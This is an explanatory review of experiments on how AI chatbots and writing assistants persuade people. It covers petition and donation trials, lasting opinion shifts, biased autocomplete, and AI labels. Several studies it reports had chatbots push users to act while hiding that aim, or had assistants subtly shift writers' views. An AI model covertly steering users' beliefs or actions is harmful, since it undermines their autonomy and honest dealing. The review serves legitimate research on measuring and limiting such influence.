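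The most demanding method is a disguised follow-up, in which researchers contact the same people again without revealing that the new survey is part of the same study. Walter's first experiment combined this with a distractor task. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how far the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out people who chose the middle answer, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest could talk to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot argued for the middle answer, whichever side of it the person had started on. Everyone then described a favourite holiday, as the distractor, before answering the question again.

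| Movement after the conversation | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Same distance from the middle | 84.2% | 62.6% |

On average, the treatment group ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the control group, or d = 0.42.

Walter later invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different researcher account, had a new header, layout and colours, and included filler questions, but the Ukraine question was the same as before. About 70% of the original participants took part, on average 29 days after the experiment, and the treatment group was still significantly closer to the middle.

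Walter gives this as one reason to doubt that demand effects explain his result. He also points out that his effect was more than three times the average bound of 0.13. His other argument is that it was unclear which answer would look good, since both open-mindedness and resistance to persuasion can seem admirable. That argument is weaker than the others, because the chatbot had told people which answer it preferred. The follow-up a month later is the best evidence, because people who had agreed out of politeness would have had little reason to do so again for an apparent stranger, although they might have recognised the question and repeated their last answer.

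The control group is a separate problem. Walter calls its chatbot neutral, but he had instructed it to confirm people's opinions and make them more confident. Everyone in the study had started away from the middle, and such answers tend to drift back toward it on their own. If the confirming chatbot prevented some of that drift, it caused part of the gap between the groups. A chatbot that discussed Ukraine without supporting any position would have given a cleaner comparison. The follow-up has the same problem because it compares the same two groups.

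### What remains after a month

Several experiments from 2025 include a survey about a month later. In the *Peer Review File* for Lin and colleagues' election study, a referee reports that around a third of the initial effect in the US experiment persisted for more than a month. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on tuition fees for immigrants, about 5 of the initial 13 percentage points remained. The calculation is

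*remaining share = later effect / initial effect*

which gives 5 / 13, or 38%. Other studies looked further ahead. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories was still lower after two months, while most of the effect in the contests with debaters and canvassers had faded after five to ten.

An effect can fade even if the first change was sincere, because people forget facts and hear the other side again from friends and newspapers. A change that lasts a month is less likely to be politeness or a passing thought, particularly if the researchers disguised the survey. These results suggest that at least a third of the measured change was more than a momentary reaction.

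One follow-up survey can't show how an effect will change over time. If a third of the effect remains after one month and it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, a ninth will remain after two. But if the effect shrank quickly in the first week and then settled, that third might remain for years. Researchers need several later surveys to distinguish these patterns, ideally with different people in each, so that answering one survey doesn't influence answers to the next.

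Dropouts can distort the remaining share. Suppose the initial effect is 10 points among all participants but 8 among those who return, and the later effect among those who return is 4. The remaining share is then 4 / 8, or 50%, because this compares the same people at two times. Dividing by 10 would give 40%, which mixes fading with differences between the people who stayed and the people who left. For a similar reason, a referee in the Lin review asked how many participants had dropped out after a month.

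Walter recalculated the original effect using only the people who later returned. It was almost the same as the effect for everyone, so those who returned had not been unusually easy to persuade. This check can't show whether the effect lasted equally well among the 30% who did not return. Researchers can calculate a pessimistic estimate by assuming that no effect remained among those people. If the remaining effect is 4 points among the 70% who return, the average over the whole group is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points.

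The share of the initial effect that remains is also less precise than it looks. If an initial effect of 10 points falls to 4, and the interval for the later effect runs from 1.5 to 6.5, the remaining share could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the initial figure.

### Judgements that can be right or wrong

Researchers can also go beyond stated opinions by giving people a task and seeing whether an AI system changes how they do it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is an early example. Participants saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so a person without bias would choose "more sad" 50% of the time.

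The first participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. When the researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, it exaggerated the tendency and classified about 65% of new sets as more sad. A new group of 50 people did the task alone and then did 300 rounds with the program. In each round they gave their own judgement, saw the program's answer and could change their mind.

When the program disagreed with them, people changed their answers about a third of the time. But they may have been deferring to it, or making a reasonable bet that a computer is better at the task. The answers they gave in each round before seeing the program's judgement of the faces are more informative, because they couldn't have copied them. On their own, people had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program as a partner, this rose to 56.3% of these initial answers on average, and to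 61.4% in the last block of rounds.

Participants could also earn a bonus of up to £2 for good performance, so giving a biased answer to please the researchers might have cost them money. This makes the result harder to explain as a demand effect than a shift on an opinion scale would be. It still doesn't prove that the faces looked sadder to them. Someone who notices that the program often chooses "more sad" may choose it whenever she is unsure, which changes her guessing strategy but not what she sees. Beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the same program as another person, the figure for the last block was 55.3%.

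In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm gave correct answers, one overestimated by about 25 points and one was erratic. People overestimated by 0.6 points on average before working with the biased algorithm and by 2.7 points afterwards. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal. Researchers could therefore compare how much people thought they had been influenced with how much their judgements had changed, which is seldom possible in surveys of political opinion.

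Glickman and Sharot also tested a judgment closer to a social belief, using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures. The share who picked white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. This task resembles an opinion question more than the others do, since no choice was strictly correct. But participants who had just seen a series of white male managers could have guessed what the experiment was about.

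None of these experiments tested whether the bias lasted, and a judgement about faces or dots is very different from a view on immigration. Paying for accuracy could still help researchers measure factual beliefs about politics. Mummolo and Peterson cite research by Bullock and colleagues in which small payments halved the gap between the factual beliefs that Democrats and Republicans reported. Some of the original gap apparently reflected party loyalty rather than sincere belief. After a chatbot had argued with participants, researchers could likewise pay them for accurate estimates of, for example, how much rents rose in a particular city. Participants who merely wanted to agree would then have a reason to say what they really thought. The method can't measure attitudes, such as support for rent control, because they have no correct answer to reward.

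## Do changed opinions lead to changed actions?

Someone who changes their mind about electoral reform after talking to a chatbot may still do nothing about it. Campaigns and charities need people to vote, donate or sign petitions, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure only survey answers. The few that also measure actions suggest that the methods that change opinions most are not always the ones that get people to act.

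### Real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight real petitions, including the Electoral Reform Society's demand that seats in parliament match how people vote and Compassion in World Farming's call to end the suffering of mother pigs.

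Participants first rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. About four in five then talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to an AI system about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated their support again and had the chance to sign.

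Participants who said yes then had to go to a signing page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click the button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Signing still takes little effort, but a participant who only wants to be polite has more reason to hesitate over giving her email address than over answering on a rating scale.

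| Action | September 2025 experiment | March 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Leaving money with the organisation instead of another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click, up to 100 | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

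The effects were smallest where participants gave up their own money or effort. The extra clicks raised only about 7p per person, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

New persuasion strategies probably don't explain the whole rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. One information prompt appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing also rose, from about 12 points to 16. The March experiment also had two new models out of four and two new petitions out of eight, and either change could have contributed.

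People in the control group also hadn't spent seven minutes talking about the petition, or been asked to sign it, before the survey gave them the chance. Some of the increase may therefore come from the request itself rather than from persuasion. Researchers could measure this by adding a group in which the chatbot describes the petition neutrally and asks people once to sign.

### What a correlation across conditions can show

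The conversations raised both petition support and signing on average. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether the versions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The September experiment had 15 versions, each pairing one of five models with one of three types of persuasive prompt. The researchers calculated each version's effects on petition support and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the March experiment, it was 0.18.

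These correlations compare conditions, not individuals. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people. The first changes 20 minds, and 10 of those people sign, along with 20 of the other 80. The second changes 40 minds, and 20 of those people sign, along with 10 of the other 60. In both groups, people who changed their minds were more likely to sign than people who did not. But each chatbot collected 30 signatures, even though the second changed twice as many minds. So the correlation across conditions can be near zero even when opinion and action are strongly linked in individuals.

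With so few conditions, the estimates are also very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. The data make a nearly perfect relationship unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one, or even a fairly strong one in the March experiment.

Sampling error also pulls a correlation towards zero. The September experiment had around 430 people per condition, so chance alone would typically move a condition's signing rate by about 2 points. For the March experiment, the researchers' test of whether the strategies differed gives a rough idea of the problem. The test statistic would average 7 if all eight strategies were equally effective, and it was 22.4. About 7 / 22.4, or 31%, of the variation in signing between strategies was therefore probably noise. Even if the attitude effects contained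 no noise at all, a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as

*0.5 × √(1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.42*

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. They are right to be tentative, because the correlations show only that nobody has yet found a relationship. The range of the effects is stronger evidence for their conclusion. Some strategies in the March experiment hardly changed support for the petition (the weakest raised it by 0.02 standard deviations), but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A chatbot can evidently get people to sign without making them noticeably more favourable to the cause.

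### Facts about the issue

The evidence that explicit argument works by supplying information is largely about attitudes, and the attitude results from the petition experiments support this view. In September, the prompt to give facts about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more tended to have larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March.

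Signing did not follow this pattern. Its correlation with learning was slightly negative in both experiments (−0.15 and −0.16), though these figures are as imprecise as the others. In September, the information prompt did about as well as the other prompts, raising signing by 12 points compared with 13 for the others. In March, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the rest.

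The claim that information prompts produce the fewest signatures therefore depends on one experiment. Even in that experiment, information had a large effect, at 16 points. The most successful strategy let the model choose freely among all the others (23.7 points). Asking people to plan when and how they would act had the next largest effect (21.2 points), followed by leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge (20.6 points).

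The strategies may have differed so little because all the chatbots had the same basic instruction to get the participant to sign. The experiment had no condition in which a chatbot argued for the cause without asking for anything, so it can't show how many people would look for a petition on their own after a chatbot changed their minds.

### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish between persuading people, which means changing what they favour, and mobilising them, which means getting them to act on what they already favour. The difference is easiest to see if the number of signatures is written as a product:

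*signatures = number of supporters × share of supporters who sign*

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people support a petition and a quarter of those supporters sign it, giving 100 signatures. If a chatbot persuades another 100 people to support the petition and they sign at the same rate, it adds only 25 signatures. It would add 100 if it changed no opinions but got half of the existing supporters to sign instead of a quarter.

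The effects in March look more like mobilisation. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations overall. If answers followed a bell-shaped curve and everyone moved by that amount, at most about 6% of people would cross any given point on the scale. Even if all of them signed as a result, that would explain less than a third of the 19.7-point increase. The calculation is rough because answers on a seven-point scale don't follow a smooth curve, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

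Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared people by how much they supported the petition before the conversation. Attitudes changed mainly among those who did not yet support it, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition raises the average attitude but still has no reason to sign. Someone who already gives the highest rating can't raise it, but may never have got round to signing anything.

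That limit at the top of the scale could by itself make attitude effects look smaller among supporters, but the researchers checked and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. The comparison was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

A field experiment shows that a chatbot can get people to vote with hardly any argument. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates current language models. Reminding its users to vote and telling them where and when raised their turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. People who use a political chatbot have probably formed political views already, so a reminder may be all that some of them need.

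If this account is right, an attitude survey can miss much of what a campaign gains from a chatbot. To recruit an opponent, the campaign has to change their mind, but an inactive supporter may need only a request and an easy way to respond. The survey would record no effect on that supporter, even if she signed a petition.

### Raising money for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a different action, charitable giving, in the project that also matched chatbots against elite debaters. In a trial first reported in June 2026, 2,888 people talked by text to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser, or to an AI system about a non-political topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

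The 18 canvassers came from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy they had tried in the petition experiments.

| | Effect on the average donation, relative to control |
|---|---|
| Claude | +21.3p |
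| Professional canvassers | +6.6p |

Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). It arose both because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude and because donors gave about 13p more on average.

Claude also relied on facts in this trial, but the result doesn't contradict the March petition experiment, in which facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures. Facts about what 50p can buy give people a reason to donate, whereas facts about child poverty give them reasons to care about it. But the trial tested only one strategy, so it can't show that this kind of information worked better than another. The researchers also didn't limit Claude to human speed, a restriction that had removed AI's lead over the coached debaters.

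The canvassers also had to type each reply during the conversation, without pasting in prepared text, and could not use their voice or physical presence. The trial is good evidence about fundraising by text message, but it provides little evidence about door-to-door fundraising.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. They detected no remaining effect of either Claude or the canvassers. This matters less to a fundraiser than a faded opinion would to a candidate, because a charity keeps a donation even if the donor never gives again, while a candidate needs a voter's new opinion to last until election day.

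### When beliefs and commitments diverge

In their Google DeepMind study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions. They compared people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read one-sided information cards. Participants could then make one commitment that cost no money, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and another that used part of their bonus.

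| Topic | Beliefs | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | changed more with AI | more willing to sign a petition | no significant difference in donations |
| Investment | changed more with AI | no significant difference in requests for an adviser | more people invested their bonus |
| Health supplements | mixed | no significant difference in requests for an adviser | no significant difference in paying for a trial |

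On health, one chatbot persuaded more people to switch their preferred supplement than the cards did, but this didn't lead to significantly more purchases. On public policy, participants always saw a petition and a charity that matched the side they ended up on, which should have favoured a link between belief and action. Petition signing changed in line with beliefs, but donations did not.

Cost could explain the policy result, but not the investment result, where people were more willing to risk money than to see an adviser. An investor who trusts the chatbot's advice may see no need for a second opinion. The same change of belief can therefore affect some actions more than others, so any single action is a poor measure of behaviour in general. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants did not know this when they chose.

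Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to make commitments on policy and health, although fewer of them became firmer in their views. This is a difference between populations, not an effect of the chatbot, but it means a company can't use belief change in one country to predict action in another.

### Votes and costlier actions

Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret, so researchers usually have to rely on what people report. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues measured voters' attitudes and intentions (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*), so they don't show how anyone voted.

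Several experiments have followed voters who used neutral chatbots. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave about half of 1,463 Californians a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave the others the guide itself. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions, but the researchers found no clear effect on whether participants said they had voted, or on which way they said they had voted. The estimates for vote direction were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

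Macdonald (2026) reports three experiments with nearly 2,900 young Americans who supported no party. A chatbot improved their knowledge of party positions on issues they cared about by about 13 percentage points, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 2,474 voters in California and Texas reported a stronger intention to vote after using an AI guide. However, people often fail to carry out such intentions.

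These chatbots were not set up to win votes for anyone, so their small effects on party choice are weak evidence of how a persuasive chatbot would affect it. To measure that, researchers would need to assign voters to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot before an election and ask them afterwards how they voted. Official records could confirm only whether they voted.

The actions in the successful experiments were also small. A signature took a few minutes, and the donations came from bonuses the researchers had just handed out. Nobody knows whether a conversation could get people to make a regular donation from their own income, attend a protest or vaccinate a child. Someone deciding on a larger commitment has more reason to wait, check the claims and ask other people.

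Researchers know even less about whether subtle influence changes what people do. The main autocomplete experiments and the study of slanted historical summaries ended with survey questions. Conlon and Schwardmann came closer by measuring decisions, but few of those concerned public policy. The petition results don't apply here, because those chatbots openly discussed a cause and asked for a signature, while a slanted summary contains no such request.

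Suggested wording can also change a person's actions before it changes their opinions. For example, a writing assistant might make someone's letter to their member of parliament more hostile to a housing scheme than the letter they would have written alone. A survey of the writer's views on housing could miss this, so researchers would also have to compare the letters people send with and without the assistant.

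## Why suggested wording might work differently from argument

When a writing assistant makes someone's letter about a housing scheme more hostile, the writer may have picked up a turn of phrase or an objection to the scheme. If it was an objection, the assistant supplied an argument, much as a persuasive chatbot does, but one sentence at a time. Suggested wording may therefore be a form of argument rather than a separate kind of influence.

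The main autocomplete experiments can't show whether suggested wording works differently from argument, because their suggestions contained reasons. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues in effect instructed GPT-3 to supply them. A typical favourable sentence from the participants' posts says that social media creates a sense of community, which is both praise and a reason to favour it.

To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts in different words. For example, an assistant could suggest to some people that tests "take up 2% of school time" and to others that they "leave 98% of school time free". This is called equivalency framing, and none of the main autocomplete experiments used it.

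People using autocomplete also write the argument themselves, under their own names, whereas someone who disagrees with a chatbot reads its argument and answers in her own words. Most psychological explanations for autocomplete's effect concern this act of writing and have little to do with the choice of words.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that a suggestion gives the writer new information, such as a benefit or drawback she didn't know about, and she takes it into account. Hackenburg and colleagues explain the success of chatbots against debaters in a similar way. If this is all that happens, the same points should work about as well presented as a list, provided people read them equally carefully.

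In biased scanning, writing about one side of an issue makes people search their memory for points that support it, and those points then come to mind more easily. The writer doesn't have to learn anything new. Most people already know that social media keeps relatives in touch and that it wastes evenings, but they don't think of everything they know when they form an opinion.

In *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Improvised Versus Non-Improvised Role-Playing in Producing Opinion Changes* (1956), King and Janis gave students a script about military service. Some students only read it, while others read it and then argued its case in their own words. Those who improvised changed their opinions more than the other students, including those who had read the script aloud.

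Self-perception theory holds that people partly work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, as an outside observer would. Someone with no firm view of standardised testing may notice that she has just written three sentences in its favour and conclude that she supports it. The theory also predicts that people will misremember what they used to think. In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own views and then recall their earlier opinions. The students' recollections resembled their new opinions. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, the assistants also shifted what participants said they had thought beforehand.

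Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. They can reduce it by changing the belief. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 rated the tasks at 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for a control group. Students paid $1 lacked the obvious excuse for lying that $20 provided, but they could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been quite enjoyable.

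Bem argued that self-perception explains this result just as well, because an observer would also conclude that someone who praises a task for $1 probably liked it. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) tested the two theories against each other in *Dissonance and Self-Perception*. Participants wrote essays in small booths, and the researchers led some of them to blame the booth for any tension they felt. These participants didn't change their attitudes if they had argued for a position they found unacceptable, but they still did if they had argued for one they could accept. Discomfort therefore seems to matter for attitude change only when people argue for a position they reject.

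The four explanations predict different results for the first autocomplete experiment of 2026, in which some people ignored every suggestion and others saw the assistant's arguments in a list before they wrote.

| Explanation | People who accept no suggested words | People who read a list before writing |
|---|---|---|
| New information | shift, if they read the suggestions | shift as much, if they read as carefully |
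| Biased scanning | shift, if the suggestions steer their thoughts | shift less, if the list steers their thoughts less |
| Self-perception | shift only if their own sentences lean towards the assistant's side | shift only as far as their essays lean that way |
| Cognitive dissonance | hardly shift, because they chose every word | hardly shift, unless they write something they reject |

### People who accepted nothing and people who read a list

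The reported shift in views among people who accepted none of the suggested words counts most clearly against dissonance, because someone who rejected every suggestion and typed what she wanted has no conflict to resolve. Self-perception could explain the shift only if the suggestions also influenced what these people wrote themselves. New information and biased scanning could explain it without that assumption, because both can work through reading the suggestions.

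How much weight the finding can bear depends on what the researchers compared. Dolan writes that the shift occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted nothing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, told him only that attitudes shifted "even including participants" who had not accepted suggestions. An average that includes these people can move even if they don't. If 30% stayed where they were and the average shift was 0.5 points, the others must have moved by

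*0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.7 points*

Separate results for people who accepted nothing would help to settle this.

The weaker effect of the list counts against new information as the whole explanation, unless people read the list less carefully. It does not necessarily support the explanations based on writing, because the people who saw the list also wrote essays and could have inferred their views from them. Self-perception predicts a smaller shift only if those essays leaned less towards testing than the essays written with autocomplete, so an equal lean would count against it.

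Biased scanning fits both findings with the fewest extra assumptions, but this is partly because it is vague about how long someone has to think about a point, or how much she has to write about it, before her opinion changes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify a mechanism and named biased scanning, self-perception and dissonance as candidates.

Jakesch and colleagues also consider whether people deferred to the assistant as an authority. Among participants who disagreed with it, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But the assistant looked like a tool rather than a person, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

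### How suggestions redirect a writer's attention

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues used replay interviews with 19 writers to study what happens between a suggestion and the finished text. Each interview began immediately after the writing task and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The replay showed the text, the cursor position and every suggestion, so participants did not have to rely on memory alone.

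In standard theories of writing, people first search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. The assistant interrupted this search by offering text whenever someone paused. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to think of one.

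Bhat and colleagues call the result reactive writing. The writer reads the suggestion, decides whether she agrees, and then adapts it or responds to it. Some participants accepted sentences merely because nothing in them contradicted what they planned to say. One participant described reading every suggestion in full for the first four sentences, then starting to press the tab key without reading to the end.

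Writers may persuade themselves as they adapt the suggested wording. One participant accepted a sentence saying that social media is good for society overall, but deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. They then felt they should explain why they agreed with the claim, and added an example from their own life. Like King and Janis's students when they improvised, the participant came up with their own support for an idea that came from elsewhere.

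The interviews also suggest that many of the ideas weren't new to the writers. The assistant raised fake news, mental health and harassment, which one participant said everyone knows are real issues. Another agreed with points they hadn't thought of while writing. Biased scanning explains these remarks better than new information does. Dissonance doesn't explain them well, because people mostly accepted sentences they found acceptable, and Fazio and colleagues found that discomfort played no part in such cases.

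The reanalysed sessions from 2023 show a similar pattern. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the final post. In a separate calculation that excluded accepted text, it was associated with about two more words that participants typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how news coverage influences which issues people think about, even when it doesn't change which side they take.

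None of this establishes what caused the change in opinions. Writers partly determined which topics the assistant suggested. The reanalysis also covers only what people wrote, so it doesn't test whether those who wrote more about addiction because of the assistant then became more critical of social media in the survey.

All 19 people interviewed used an assistant, so there was no comparison group to show how often writers lose their train of thought without one. The interviewer also kept asking about the suggestions, which may have made them seem more important than they were. Researchers could get closer to a causal answer by randomly assigning the topic of each suggestion, then checking whether that topic appears in the essay and in the survey answers.

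### Arguing back

Counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message, either silently or in a reply. It helps people resist persuasion because each objection reminds them of a reason for the view they already hold. For example, if a chatbot recommends exercising in the morning and someone replies that evening exercise relieves stress, she reminds herself of a reason to prefer the evening.

In a debate, a person searches her memory for reasons to keep her view, but when she writes with autocomplete, she often searches for reasons to support the suggestion she has accepted. Her own words may therefore work against persuasion in a debate and aid it with autocomplete, even if the argument and the suggested wording contain the same facts.

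People seem to argue back less when they think their partner is an AI system. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position.

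Participants who thought they were talking to an AI system expressed less open disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in its programming. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying if they expect to fail.

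Three further tests support this account. The AI system's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the system could be persuaded. It also shrank when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and it disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. This is better evidence than a correlation between arguing less and changing more, because the researchers changed people's reasons for arguing and the advantage changed too. But the replies can't have been identical in both groups after the first exchange. A model has to spend part of its reply on rebuttals if the participant keeps objecting, and may have more room for new points if the participant doesn't.

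The effect does not appear in every study. In one study of conspiracy theories, conversations with an AI system reduced belief whether or not participants recognised it as AI, according to the headline of PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. People who believe in a conspiracy may care enough to argue with any partner, whereas few people feel strongly about when to exercise.

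Someone who doesn't object may also have stopped listening. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study in which 482 US adults made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI response. Agreement made them more confident in their choice, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. Instead, they tended to see the disagreeing AI as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions. They read only one response, so the result is compatible with Tomaino and Jung's finding that AI has no advantage in a one-way message.

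Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people are more open to opposing policy positions when the message comes from AI, according to Stanford (2025). This may be because they think AI has less of a motive to persuade them. Reluctance to argue with a machine doesn't easily explain the finding, since people reading a message have nobody to argue with. People can also be open to a message without changing their opinion.

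Argyle and colleagues found little difference in persuasiveness between conversations and static text, which suggests that thinking actively about a message doesn't always make it more persuasive. One possible reason is that conversation leads people to develop both the chatbot's points and their own objections, which partly cancel out.

Autocomplete may give people less reason to object, because the assistant has no visible position to argue against. Still, two of the 19 people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said the suggestions made them want to argue the other side. Self-perception and biased scanning both predict that such people would move away from the assistant's position, or at least not towards it. Researchers could test this by comparing writers whose essays rebut the suggestions with writers who adopt them, although those who rebut them probably held firmer views to begin with.

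### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A clearer test would hold the facts constant and independently vary the wording and whether people read or write. Everyone outside a control group would see the same five facts in favour of standardised testing. Half would see them in neutral sentences, such as "tests take up 2% of school time and leave 98% for other things", and half in slanted ones, such as "tests leave 98% of school time free". Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned either to read the sentences or to write an essay with the sentences as suggestions.

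The readers should see the same text as the writers, for the same length of time. A replay tool like the one Bhat and colleagues built could do this. Each reader would watch a recording of one writer's session, including the suggestions the writer rejected and the sentences the writer typed. The main difference between the reader and the writer would then be that only the writer wrote the essay.

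Here are some invented results for average support on a scale from 0 to 100, with a control group at 50.

| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 54 | 57 |
| Slanted wording | 55 | 62 |

Reading the neutral facts raises support by 4 points, which is the effect of the information or of the reminder. Slanted wording adds only 1 point for readers. Writing adds 3 points when the wording is neutral. The remaining question is whether slanted wording matters more to writers than to readers:

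*interaction = (62 − 57) − (55 − 54) = 4 points*

An interaction like the one in the table would suggest that slanted phrases matter mainly when people adopt them as their own. If only new information mattered, all four groups would score about the same. If suggested wording worked only as a series of small arguments, the wording would make little difference in either column.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. With a standard deviation of 28 points, researchers would need about 1,540 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point interaction. Adding a baseline question whose answers correlate at 0.8 with the final answers would reduce this to about 550 per group.

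The design separates the effects of information, wording and writing, but researchers would need further measurements to distinguish biased scanning, self-perception and dissonance, because all three predict that writing matters. To test for biased scanning, they could ask people to list whatever comes to mind about testing before giving an opinion, then count the points on each side. To test for self-perception, they could measure how firm people's views are weeks before they write, since people with weak views should rely most on what they have just written.

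To test for dissonance, researchers could borrow the method of Fazio and colleagues and tell some writers that the screen's brightness may make them uneasy. If those writers changed their opinions less than the others, discomfort would be part of the explanation. The comparison would be most useful among people who already opposed testing, because they are the most likely to have written something they disagree with.

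## Do labels, warnings and disclosure reduce the influence?

If people seldom argue back against an AI system, telling them more about it might make them start. The persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright published in 1994, holds that people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. But researchers have tested very different messages under the name of warnings or transparency. Before a chat about rent control, a user might read that:

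- the replies come from an AI system
- AI systems can be biased
- this AI system leans towards the party she opposes
- this AI system has instructions to make her support rent control

Only the last message states the system's intended effect on the reader. Many seemingly conflicting results come from experiments that tested different messages.

### Labels that identify AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest label, a statement of who wrote the text, on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, later published in *PNAS Nexus*. Each participant read a text by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about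 the author.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, the rise was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Among people who believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels was 1.82 points, and the interval only just included zero. But the comparison with no label is more relevant to policy, because laws that require AI labels would leave human texts unlabelled.

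Some earlier studies seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But people can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly notes that disclosure often changes how people evaluate AI content more readily than what they select or share.

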